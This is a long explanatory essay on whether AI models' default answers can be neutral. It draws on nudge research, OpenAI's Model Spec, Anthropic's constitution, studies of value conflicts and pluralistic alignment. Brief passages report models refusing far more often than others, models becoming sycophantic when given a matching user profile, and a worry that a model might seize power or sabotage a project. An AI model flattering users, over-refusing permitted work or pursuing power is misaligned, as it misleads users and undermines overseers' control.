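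Larger models weren't reliably more coherent, which contradicts Mazeika and colleagues. Letting a model reason before it answered often helped more than size. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of its family, passed 25.3% of the time without reasoning and 58.2% with it, while the full-sized GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% without reasoning. Of the six models tested both ways, only GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with reasoning, falling from 79.5% to 70.7%.

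The pass rate makes the models look less consistent than they are, because a ladder has six steps and a drop at any one of them fails the whole ladder. If each step independently avoided a drop 92% of the time, only about 60% of ladders would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a curve that never falls fitted the results well on average, so most ladders rose overall.

But the test is too lenient in another way, because a flat line passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, and its average winning rates were notably flat across the seven versions. A flat line can be reasonable, since somebody might prefer the bookshop to any bakery. It can also mean the model ignored the difference between a poor bakery and an excellent one, and the pass rate alone doesn't show which is the case.

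The study reports less coherence on religion and personal freedom than on life and species, and suggests that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. These three categories contain one, three and four ladders, so the comparison is very uncertain.

### Tendencies and preferences

The evidence for average tendencies is strong. With about 100,000 conversations per model, chance can't explain a gap of 0.38 standard deviations between two versions of Claude, even if a user would struggle to notice it. The reluctance to recommend leaving a partner appeared in all four models that van Nuenen tested, each from a different company.

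Other evidence suggests that models have stable preferences, but on a narrower range of subjects. Claude's positions on the divisive survey questions stayed much the same without the survey instructions, and a smaller Claude model gave similar answers. Naming the user's country rarely changed the position taken in advice. Models also almost always rank a better version of an outcome above a worse one.

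The evidence doesn't show that a model has a single, consistent set of priorities that predicts its choices in new situations. It also doesn't justify assigning a model to a national culture from one questionnaire format. If a model prefers one option to another only when it has to answer "A" or "B", the preference may come from the way the question is asked.

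## Whether a default can be neutral

According to a well-known argument about choice, a developer who tries to remove the lean from a model's default answers cannot make them fully neutral. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the argument famous in *Nudge* (2008) with the example of a school cafeteria director who learns that the order of the food affects what children take. She can put the healthiest food first, put the most profitable first, set the order at random, or try to match what the children would have picked on their own. The food has to go in some order, so her arrangement will influence the children whether or not she wants it to.

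Applied to AI models, the argument goes like this:

1. A model that receives an underspecified request has to respond somehow.
2. Most people keep what they get.
3. The alternatives serve different people's interests.
4. So any default serves some interests over others, and none is neutral.

The claim that the model has to respond is hard to dispute. A refusal is a response, and so is a list of questions, which gives the baker work she may have hoped to avoid.

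The claim about interests is true of many defaults, including some that seem purely stylistic. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in one ChatGPT model's answers. A teaser may keep someone talking after they have what they need. Two months earlier, OpenAI had shortened another model's default thinking time because users preferred faster responses. This helped people with easy questions but may have hurt those with hard ones who never changed the setting. It presumably also saved the company money. But rounded buttons on the bakery site don't favour anyone's interests over anyone else's, so the argument can't show that *no* default is neutral.

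Whether a default can be neutral also depends on what "neutral" means. Political philosophers who debate whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life separate a policy's effects from its aims and its justification. A government might choose Sunday as everyone's weekly day off because most offices already close then. It isn't aiming to help Christians, but the policy suits them better than it suits Jews or Muslims. John Rawls, the most influential of these philosophers, thought that a state could be neutral in its aims but not in its effects.

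The argument about defaults concerns their effects. If a developer's model puts Stripe on every shop's website, Stripe gets the business, even if the developer has no wish to favour it.

### Do people keep what they get?

A default that everybody changes has little effect, so the size of the problem depends on how many people keep it. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied a large American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among earlier employees who had to sign up themselves.

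*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with about 74,000 participants in total. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about three quarters when it is made the default. The effects varied widely and tended to be larger when people took the default as a recommendation or felt that they already had the default option.

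Averages like this one may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined more than 400 estimates for nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues replied with *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, which corrects the same data for unpublished studies and puts the average at 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14.

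The correction is a good reason to distrust 0.68 as an exact figure, but a weaker reason to think that defaults do nothing. This is because the average also covers reminders, labels and other nudges, and Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't. The pension result came from one company's own records, and the difference was far too large to be explained by chance.

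A chatbot's defaults could be weaker or stronger than a pension plan's. The baker can change a colour with one short sentence, which is easier than filling in a pension form. But a new employee knows there is a pension plan to join or leave, while the baker may not know that her site has a framework. People also often ask a chatbot for a recommendation, so they have a reason to treat its choice as one.

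There is little direct evidence on how many chatbot users change the default style. ChatGPT has a menu that lets users choose a base style and adjust features such as warmth and emoji use, but OpenAI's release notes don't include the number who do. Only a small share of responses came from the Nerdy personality, and that was only one of the options.

Figures on the choice of model are somewhat more informative. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering, generally had to select it themselves. GPT-5 then became the default for all logged-in users, and the system began choosing automatically when to use reasoning. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported that the share of users who used reasoning on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The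 new system was also heavily publicised and changed what free users could get, so the default may explain only part of the increase.

The same launch removed GPT-4o, an older model whose devoted users protested so loudly that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. In January 2026, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The share among paying customers must have been higher, because most users don't pay. Still, both cases fit the usual pattern, in which a few people care a great deal about a default and most keep whatever it is.

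### Leaving something out

Some animal advocates use the argument against AI companies. Suppose a chatbot answers a request for a quick dinner idea with a garlic shrimp recipe that doesn't mention shrimp welfare. The company may say its model has no agenda. The advocates reply that silence about animals is itself an agenda, because it favours convenience and the way most people already eat.

One objection is that leaving something out isn't the same as endorsing its opposite. The recipe also omits the wages of the people who caught the shrimp and the Jewish dietary law against eating them. It omits the arguments both for and against eating shrimp, so if leaving out an argument meant endorsing the opposite view, leaving out both would amount to endorsing both sides.

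This is right about endorsement, but people can still draw conclusions from what an answer leaves out. If the baker asks whether her list of allergens is complete and the answer doesn't mention sesame, she will reasonably conclude that sesame isn't missing from her list. Someone who asks for a dinner idea has no reason to expect a full list of moral considerations.

OpenAI seems to accept that silence can steer people. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* says the company considers refusing to discuss a topic a form of agenda. But a model that refuses to discuss factory farming when asked is withholding information from someone who wants it, which is different from not raising the subject when nobody has asked.

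The objection also addresses only the model's silence about shrimp. It doesn't answer the stronger part of the advocates' complaint, that the model suggested shrimp when chickpeas would have fitted the request just as well. Even if the suggestion endorses nothing, people will eat more shrimp if enough of them follow it.

### Neutrality by degrees

Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, some defaults may be more neutral than others. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that full political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, since people disagree about what it requires and bias can enter through training data, algorithms and users' own behaviour. Drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, they also argue that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to get closer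 to it.

Some approaches to neutrality apply to a single answer. A model can refuse to discuss a political question, avoid taking a side, present several reasonable views, or be open about its slant. Others apply to a whole system, or to the range of systems people can choose from, where different models might lean in different directions. All of these approaches have drawbacks. A refusal treats both sides of a dispute alike but leaves the user without information, and a variety of slanted models helps only people who use more than one.

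You need a baseline to say that one default is closer to neutral than another. One possible baseline is what people choose when they have to decide without a default. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would donate their organs. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, and when the default was to donate, 82% stayed donors. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate. By this baseline, the default to donate was 3 percentage points from neutral, and the default not to donate was 37 points away. The study was small, but a developer could run the same comparison with a choice of page layouts.

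Another baseline is what people would have done without the model. Suppose that 90% of the people who ask for a dinner idea would otherwise have cooked something with animal products, and that 30% of them, whatever their habits, cook what the model suggests. The results depend on the default:

- If the model always suggests meat or fish, 93% of the dinners contain animal products (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9).
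- If it always suggests a plant-based dish, 63% do (0.7 × 0.9).
- If it suggests a plant-based dish one time in ten, the share stays at 90%.

By this standard, a default is neutral overall if its answers vary in the same proportions as people's habits. Preference training encourages a model to give the most common answer nearly every time, which isn't neutral even towards the status quo, because it makes the majority's habit even more common.

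The advocates can object that this baseline treats present eating habits as the natural starting point, which is what they dispute. Thaler and Sunstein raise another difficulty about the cafeteria, where the children may have no settled preference apart from the way the food is arranged. Likewise, many people ask for a dinner idea because they haven't decided what they want. To measure neutrality, we therefore first have to judge what to compare the default with, and people who disagree about that judgement will disagree about the result.

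### OpenAI's levels of authority

The two companies with the most detailed published accounts of model behaviour deal with this problem differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. The Spec's defaults also have levels, which determine how easily somebody can change them.

| Level | Source of the instructions | What overrides them |
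|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, through the Model Spec only | Nothing that anyone says in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root rules; OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | Businesses that build on the models; some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; a business can explicitly change the defaults |
| User | The people who use the product; some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; a user or business can explicitly change the defaults |
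| Guideline | The Spec's weakest defaults | Any instruction, or merely the context |

For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as possible at this level to avoid being paternalistic. It also says it writes defaults down to make the model easier for people to predict, though a model could in theory work out from general principles whether a programmer wants an explanation or just code.

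Tone and style are guidelines, but truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can change. In its commentary on the Spec, OpenAI calls these firmer defaults "anchors for trust and predictability". If the baker writes in a jokey way, the model may make the copy on her site jokier without being told to. But it shouldn't become vaguer about allergens just because she mentions that she finds allergy warnings silly.

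On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI now also wants its models to show "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

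The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. One exception that matters for coding agents is that users can now explicitly waive the principle about controlling side effects, such as deleting files nobody mentioned, because it moved from the root level to the user level.

The new version drops most of the detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI's reason is that style should suit each user's language, culture and personal preferences, as shown by their comments and context. The requirement to be objective is still strict. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it expects them to like it.

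Mowshowitz quotes an example from the new Spec in which a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision on government agencies. The good answer covers what the decision does, what its supporters claim for it and what its critics fear. The bad answer opens with the court's conservative majority making it harder for agencies to do their jobs. The example gives a usable test of one kind of neutrality, which is to ask the model the same question with "Democrat" and with "Republican" in its memory and compare the answers. However, a model could pass this test while slanting every answer the same way.

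The scheme depends on separating style from truthfulness, and the experiments on warmth cast doubt on whether that is possible. If ChatGPT becomes warmer because a user seems to want it, it could also become slightly less truthful, even though nobody gave the explicit instruction that the Spec requires.

Someone also has to decide which defaults count as style. Earlier versions had whole user-level sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and the update removed them as part of the style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." His objection is reasonable, because a company that classifies care for people as style has taken a view about values, even if it expects the new section on care to serve the same purpose.

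### Anthropic's appeal to judgement

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document written mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI says that it writes the Model Spec mainly for people, who can use it to tell a bug from an intended feature. Anthropic describes Claude with words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude, which learned from human text, to reason with human concepts by default.

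The constitution has a few absolute prohibitions but generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, partly because of how training generalises. If Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this wouldn't help the person, Claude might learn the intended rule, but it might also learn that it is the sort of assistant that protects itself first. The persona selection model gives reason for the same worry about training on manner.

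Anthropic also differs from OpenAI in how it thinks about instructions. OpenAI's levels are about who has the authority to decide. In Anthropic's view, an operator or user who changes a default supplies context that changes which action is best, while the standard for good behaviour stays the same. If the baker says that most of her customers are over eighty, large type becomes the better choice by the same standard that favoured ordinary type before.

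The two companies want similar behaviour on contested political questions. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who keeps their own views private because they have to serve people with opposing ones. But it doesn't want this reticence to produce false balance where the evidence is clear. Civil servants can stay neutral as a professional duty without believing that every policy is equally good.

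Defaults that rely on judgement are harder for outsiders to check. If Claude builds a single page for one baker and an online shop for another, both could be sensible readings of the context, or one could be a mistake, and an outsider may not be able to tell which from the constitution. A rule would make the mistake easier to spot, but following it would also give the wrong site to any baker whose needs it didn't cover.

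Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI and Anthropic are converging. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's update echoes Anthropic's approach. Mowshowitz still sees a contrast between rules of action and character, and thinks it has, if anything, grown. Both could be right, since OpenAI has adopted the language of values but kept the chain of command.

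### Tobacco and shrimp

OpenAI's commentary gives an example that tests both approaches. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI's preferred response mentions heavy regulation and a competitive market, then helps with the plan. In the response it counts as a violation, the model first lists ethical questions for the founder to consider.

Someone who thinks cigarettes should be illegal won't find the first response neutral. It helps the founder, and if the company does well, some of its customers will become ill. The second response isn't neutral either, because it asks the founder to justify a legal business, which no chatbot would ask of someone opening a bakery.

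OpenAI defends its choice on the grounds that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. If models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a serious argument, particularly for a company with hundreds of millions of users who disagree about morality. But it is a moral argument, and someone who puts public health above autonomy could reject it. Even though the plan doesn't say whether selling tobacco is wrong, the reason for writing it that way depends on a moral view about how much a founder's freedom should count.

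OpenAI more or less admits this in the same commentary, which says that what counts as "helpful and safe" comes from "inherently value-laden decision-making", and that greater intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make.

Claude would probably write the plan too. The constitution warns against lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical advice, and a business plan would contribute only indirectly to anyone's illness. The approaches are more likely to diverge where the founder leaves something open, such as who the customers should be. The plan could aim at adults who already smoke, or at eighteen-year-olds in countries that hardly regulate advertising. Under the chain of command, a model should mainly work out what the founder would want, within the law and the Spec's limits on harm. Claude should also give some independent weight to the eighteen-year-olds' interests,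 as a decent consultant might. This could lead it to choose existing smokers even if it guessed that the founder would prefer the younger market.

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic has narrowed, because OpenAI's document now also includes minimizing harm among its values. Their remaining disagreement on this point is about how far a model should act on its own view. The new Spec warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

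The companies differ less on the request for a dinner idea. Under OpenAI's rules, the model makes its best guess about what the user wants, and a popular dish is a reasonable guess if it has no other information. If the user has mentioned being a vegetarian, the model should take that into account. Infobae describes a similar example from the new Spec, in which a model comparing job offers uses a preference for predictable hours that the person mentioned earlier. The model has to make this assumption visible so that the person can correct it. This approach respects the user's values, but it counts a shrimp's interests only through people who can give the model instructions.

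Anthropic's constitution includes the interests of non-human beings that matter morally among the many things Claude should weigh. Some advocates complained that an earlier version ignored animals, and that complaint no longer applies. But because these interests are only one consideration among many, and the document also warns against moralising, Claude could still suggest garlic shrimp without departing from it.

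A plant-based default wouldn't be neutral either, as most of its supporters acknowledge. They argue that if every option favours someone, a developer should pick the one with the best moral case. The impossibility of neutrality isn't enough to support that conclusion, which also depends on what standard a developer may use when choosing for people who don't share it.

### Where models disagree

Published principles can't settle every conflict in advance, so models often have to fill the gaps. To find out how they do this, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that each forced a trade-off between two values from Huang and colleagues' list. In one, a user asks whether an internet company that serves rich cities and poor rural areas should charge the poorer customers less,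 which sets social equity against business effectiveness.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. Other models, mainly versions of Claude, scored how far each answer favoured a value, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, which would be 0 if all the scores were the same and 3 if half were 0 and half were 6.

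On more than 220,000 requests, at least two models differed meaningfully. On more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed. For instance, Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for cheaper internet in poor areas, while GPT-4.1 stressed profit.

In the cases with the most disagreement, Claude models prioritised ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity more often than the other models did. OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok tended to favour emotional depth. Preferences for other values, including business effectiveness and social equity, did not clearly vary by company.

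The models also differed in what they refused. Claude models turned down potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models, but usually explained why and offered an alternative. OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to refuse without an explanation. Grok 4 was more likely to write things that the others treated as harmful, such as dark comedy about suicide. But all twelve models refused more often when a request carried a risk of child grooming.

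Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec. On the requests with high disagreement, all five were 5 to 13 times as likely to break at least one of its principles. In some cases the Spec seemed to be at fault. Under its principles, a model should assume the best about users and avoid helping with harm, but it may be unable to do both when a question about a risky subject has a legitimate research use. The models appeared to take arbitrary positions in such conflicts.

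Deciding what counted as a violation was also difficult. The three models that judged compliance had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the judges had passed half of the answers overall, this would mean that two of them agreed about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A rule that leaves this much room for interpretation gives a model less guidance than its wording suggests.

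The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The values came from Claude's conversations and Claude did much of the scoring, which could make Claude look more principled than the other models. Differences in pretraining may explain some of the disagreement that the researchers connect with the Spec. They designed the requests to force a choice, so the results don't show how often ordinary requests contain such a conflict. All the models are now more than a year old, and OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since.

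The results still give reason to doubt that a model will stay neutral wherever its developer says nothing. On tens of thousands of requests, models took opposite sides without being instructed to take one. A model could have answered the pricing question by setting out both policies and the drawbacks of each, and some of the answers may have done so.

Defaults that all models share are harder to detect this way. If twelve models suggest garlic shrimp to everyone who asks for a dinner idea, their scores on animal welfare will be nearly identical, and a test that looks for disagreement between companies would find almost none. Someone would have to think of an alternative, such as chickpeas, to notice the shared default.

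## Which defaults developers should aim for

A developer often can't avoid favouring someone, so it needs a standard for choosing. Writers on the subject support at least seven:

- what most users prefer
- what this particular user would choose on reflection
- what everyone affected could accept
- variety across users
- benefit to people outside the conversation
- caution, with mistakes that are easy to undo
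- asking instead of assuming

All of them sound sensible, and for many requests they lead to the same answer. When they don't, the developer has to decide which matters most for that kind of request.

### Pleasing the person who asked

When a model knows nothing about a user, the default most people prefer is the best guess at what she wants, and using it means the developer doesn't have to impose its own taste. Even Guo and colleagues, who criticise image models, accept this as a starting point. Ordinary preference training already comes close to this standard. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that such training fits models to an average preference and treats differences between people as noise. The main weakness of following the majority is that the same minority can lose every time, like the small shops that got a framework because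 software firms preferred one.

Majority preferences also come from quick choices, such as when the baker picked the draft with the animated photograph. The reflective standard instead uses what she would want after thinking it over. The research organisation Forethought supports something close to this for important decisions. Its *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* reports that current models often start a detailed analysis before they have enough context. Forethought would prefer them to check first whether the person is approaching the decision in the right way, for instance whether they are consulting enough people or considering enough options.

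But a model can only guess what somebody would think on reflection, and that guess can easily turn into the model's or its developer's view of what is best for that person. It is safer for the model to mention the missing consideration, in this case who will update the prices, and let the baker think it over.

### Counting everyone else

Contractualism is the view that people with different values should follow principles they could all agree to under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should aim for such agreements. Their best argument is that nobody would then simply impose their views on everyone else. Gabriel had already made a similar proposal, and added that people would choose different principles for different kinds of AI, just as they do for individuals and companies.

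To make the idea exact, Levine and colleagues suggest a formula from bargaining theory. For each of the *N* people affected, Δuᵢ(x) is how much better off an arrangement *x* leaves them than no agreement would. The best arrangement has the largest product:

Δu₁(x) · Δu₂(x) · ... · Δu_N(x)

Suppose a glossy site without photo descriptions is worth 12 to the baker and nothing to a blind customer, while a plainer, accessible one is worth 5 to the baker and 4 to the customer. The glossy site scores higher if the gains are added (12 against 9), but the accessible site scores higher if they are multiplied (20 against 0). Multiplying gives a score of zero to any arrangement that gives somebody nothing, because that person has no reason to agree to it.

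Nobody can gather a bakery's customers to negotiate over its website, so Levine and colleagues propose simpler substitutes. A model can simulate the negotiation, estimate what would happen if everyone followed the same policy, or apply a rule based on earlier agreements. It should use the methods that take more computation only when the extra accuracy justifies it. For photo descriptions, a rule is enough. Estimating what would happen if everyone followed the same policy is especially useful for choosing defaults, because a model's default actually does apply to millions of people.

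*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) answers the worry that people won't agree by appealing to norms they would hypothetically accept. The weakness is that this imagined agreement depends on who imagines it. The approach works only if the model represents the absent parties well, and a model that has learned mostly from Western text may imagine the norms that Western people would accept. Animals such as shrimp can't negotiate, so somebody has to decide whether their interests are represented.

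Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that models should go beyond avoiding arrangements that others would reject, and sometimes act to benefit people other than the user, even if this makes them slightly less helpful. One of its examples is a city planner who points out a flood risk and suggests better drainage without being asked. Forethought expects the cumulative benefit of such habits to be enormous as AI systems do more of society's work.

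One objection to defaults that serve the public is that a company could pass off its own politics or commercial interests as the public good. Forethought proposes limiting these defaults to uncontroversial benefits and publishing them. That answers much of the objection, but the limit also excludes most cases in which people disagree about what the public good is. Customers may not want an assistant that also serves other people, and those who don't can switch to a competitor.

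Forethought also considers whether a model that cares about good outcomes might seize power to bring them about. It therefore prefers narrow habits, such as "flag large risks", to broad goals, and would rank those habits below rules against deception and sabotage. It also acknowledges that if a model with such habits sabotaged a research project, investigators would find it harder to tell whether the model was pursuing power or acting on misguided good intentions.

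### How much variety, and for what

Developers whose models give different users different answers are treating human disagreement as something to preserve. Researchers call this aim pluralistic alignment, and Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts the perspective somebody specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would.

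Sorensen and colleagues also describe the limits of each approach. Presenting every reasonable view can create false balance if the developer counts too many views as reasonable. Steering by broad labels can produce stereotypes. Matching a population's opinions repeats the harmful ones in proportion, and somebody must first decide which population a worldwide product should match.

Matching the mix of preferences in a population can also leave fewer users with what they want. Suppose 70% of bakers want a one-page site and 30% want several pages. If the model always builds one page, 70% of bakers get what they want. If it builds one page 70% of the time at random, only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% do. Unless the model can tell which bakers want which site, developers need another reason to vary its output, such as protecting a million shops from the same security flaw.

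Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that anyone who claims a model is pluralistic has to specify whose judgements count. They imagine two groups of equal size, where one prefers option A 80% of the time and the other prefers it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences would match the overall population perfectly but be badly wrong about both groups. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a human population to compare with. None of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

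Whether variety is good at all depends on what the answer is for. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, separates four purposes:

| Purpose | Effect of more variety | Bakery example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Usually bad, because some answers will be wrong | Which allergens the site must list |
| Usefulness and creativity | Usually good, because people want new ideas | Slogans for the window |
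| Fair representation | Good, because sameness leaves groups out | Who appears in pictures of customers |
| Safety | Bad, because protection should be reliable | Refusing to hide an allergen |

One request can involve several purposes. Dhingra argues that when somebody asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the model should be consistent about drug interactions and dangerous doses but offer a range of treatments. Variety can also be harmless at one level and harmful at another. For example, two programs can differ in every line, but they should produce the same result.

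Improving a model for one purpose can make it worse for another. Dhingra cites research in which reward models trained for safety gave lower scores to African American English, and other work in which leaving out patients' age and race avoided stereotypes but made diagnoses less accurate. The framework identifies such conflicts but doesn't resolve them. It does rule out applying the same level of variety to everything a model does, which is roughly the effect of turning up the randomness.

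### Caution and questions

When a model has to guess, it can choose the option that would do the least harm if the guess is wrong. If an agent saves compressed copies of the baker's photographs next to the originals, she can undo the change in a minute, but if it overwrites them, she may have to bake and photograph everything again. OpenAI's Model Spec partly supports this standard with its principle about controlling side effects. The standard's weakness is that the option that sounds most cautious isn't always the least harmful. For example, advice to talk things over with a controlling partner sounds more cautious than advice to leave, but it may be more dangerous.

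A model that asks the user for missing information doesn't have to guess, and missing information can make it fail much more often. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed some of the details from reports of real software problems, and a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then let models ask questions before the agent started, with GPT-5 playing a user who had the full report. When GPT-5 also asked the questions, it asked 5.1 on average, and the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The agent did equally well when the questions came from a much smaller model, which they had trained to ask about useful things that a user could answer, and which asked only 3.0 on average.

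Beyond a certain number, extra questions often didn't help and sometimes made the results worse by adding irrelevant information. Real users, unlike simulated ones, also get bored, so the downside of asking is probably greater in practice. Some questions are useless because the person doesn't know the answer. Instead of asking the baker "Which framework would you like?", a model could ask "Who will change the prices?", which she can answer and which provides much the same information.

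Asking often is different from knowing when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask for clarification, reports that methods with similar rates of asking can differ a lot in how well they judge whether a question is needed. Its own agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of all cases, vague and clear. An agent that always asked would get a perfect score on the first measure but would annoy users with needless questions when their requests were clear.

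Models can also state an assumption and continue, which is a middle option between asking and silently choosing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, lists this as one of three ways they respond to vague requests, along with asking and showing no awareness of the gap. A stated assumption ("I've built a plain page because you'll be editing it yourself") takes the baker a few seconds to read and shows her that there was a choice. For most low-stakes gaps, this seems better than either silence or a list of questions.

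### Five cases

**The look of the bakery site.** The standards favour different colours, but little depends on the choice. Most people might prefer cream and brown, and the 58% calculation counts against assigning schemes at random, but the design should also set the baker's shop apart. A good default would base the colours on the information the model has about the bakery, such as its name or a photograph of the sign, so that sites vary without random assignment. Readable text, keyboard control and photo descriptions help people who never see the conversation, with almost no downside for the baker, and none of the standards gives a reason to leave them out.

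For the software the site is built on, most of the standards favour something simple that the baker can maintain or move elsewhere. A popular framework may satisfy most users, but on reflection she would probably care more about being able to update the site herself. Whoever takes over the site would also prefer simple software, and so would a cautious developer. The exception is the standard of variety, which favours using different software across sites so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. But it would be unfair to give one baker worse software for that protection. A developer can instead vary the choice among tools that suit the task equally well, and leave out components the site doesn't need. For example, a bakery that doesn't sell online is best protected from flaws in a payment library by not having one.

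**Feedback on a business plan in different languages.** Claude's answers are warmer in Hindi than in Russian, and the standards allow some of that difference. Varying the tone can be useful because users may expect different manners. But the facts about the rent are the same in both languages, and the owner's family and lender also depend on them. Developers should therefore aim for answers that identify the same serious problems in every language, whatever the tone. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating language or country as a substitute for culture, so developers also shouldn't assume that everybody who writes in Hindi wants gentle criticism. If training for warmth unavoidably makes answers less accurate, developers should put accuracy first, because an owner who relies on inaccurate feedback could lose her savings.

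**A dinner recipe when the diet is unstated.** This request divides the standards most clearly.

| Standard | Likely suggestion |
|---|---|
| Most users' preference | A popular dish, probably with meat or fish |
| This user's reflective choice | Hard to guess; perhaps something cheaper or healthier than usual |
| Acceptable to everyone affected | A dish that fits most diets and religions, such as chickpea curry |
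| Variety | Different dishes for different people, some of them plant-based |
| Benefit to third parties | A plant-based dish, if animals count |
| Caution | A dish without common allergens, or a clear warning |
| Asking | "Is there anything you don't eat?" |

Chickpea curry does well by several standards, even leaving animal welfare aside, because more people can eat it. But a developer whose model always suggested it would be steering people away from meat, which most of them eat. That also fails Forethought's test of being uncontroversial, at least for now. A list of two or three quick dishes, with the main allergens named and at least one dish free of animal products, would probably have the broadest support. Nearly everyone would find something they could eat, and the model wouldn't lecture anyone. The list still wouldn't be neutral, because one dish has to come first, as in the school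 cafeteria.

Suppose the baker gives an agent an hour to fix her slow menu page, and it succeeds in ten minutes. It could stop, or spend the remaining fifty minutes redesigning the site. Nearly every standard supports stopping, reporting what it did and offering to do more. The baker would have to check a redesign, and accepting an offer is easier than undoing unwanted work, though some users would enjoy the surprise. If the agent noticed that the menu leaves out an allergen, benefit to third parties would be a good reason to tell her, but not to edit the menu without permission, since the agent may be wrong about the recipe.

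Asking for clarification helps agents less with unclear limits than with unclear goals. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on underspecified tasks, estimates that clarification would raise completion by 15.4 percentage points when the goal is unclear, but would raise compliance with limits by only 4.5 points when those are unclear. Developers should therefore also give agents conservative limits from the start. The study also found that how often agents asked varied about twice as much between the software packages around the models as between the models.

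### Personalisation as a way out

A model that knew each user well would need fewer defaults. It would suggest chickpeas to a vegetarian and shrimp to someone who loves shrimp. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this approach instead of fitting everyone to one average. The case is strong for matters that mainly affect the user, such as diet, layout and the length of answers.

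A personalised model still needs a default for new users until it has learned something about them. Personalisation also doesn't help people outside the conversation, such as the bakery's blind customers. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish personalisation from pluralism, because predicting what one person likes doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population.

Flattery is a more immediate danger. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models with different background before the same question. A one-paragraph profile that matched the user, placed directly before the question, increased inappropriate agreement more than any other background. A mismatched profile made little difference, and a long run of unrelated science and coding questions slightly reduced agreement, so extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. Earlier conversation that revealed a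 personality also increased agreement, even when the personality was someone else's. The background was all written in advance, so the results don't show how the effect develops over months of real use.

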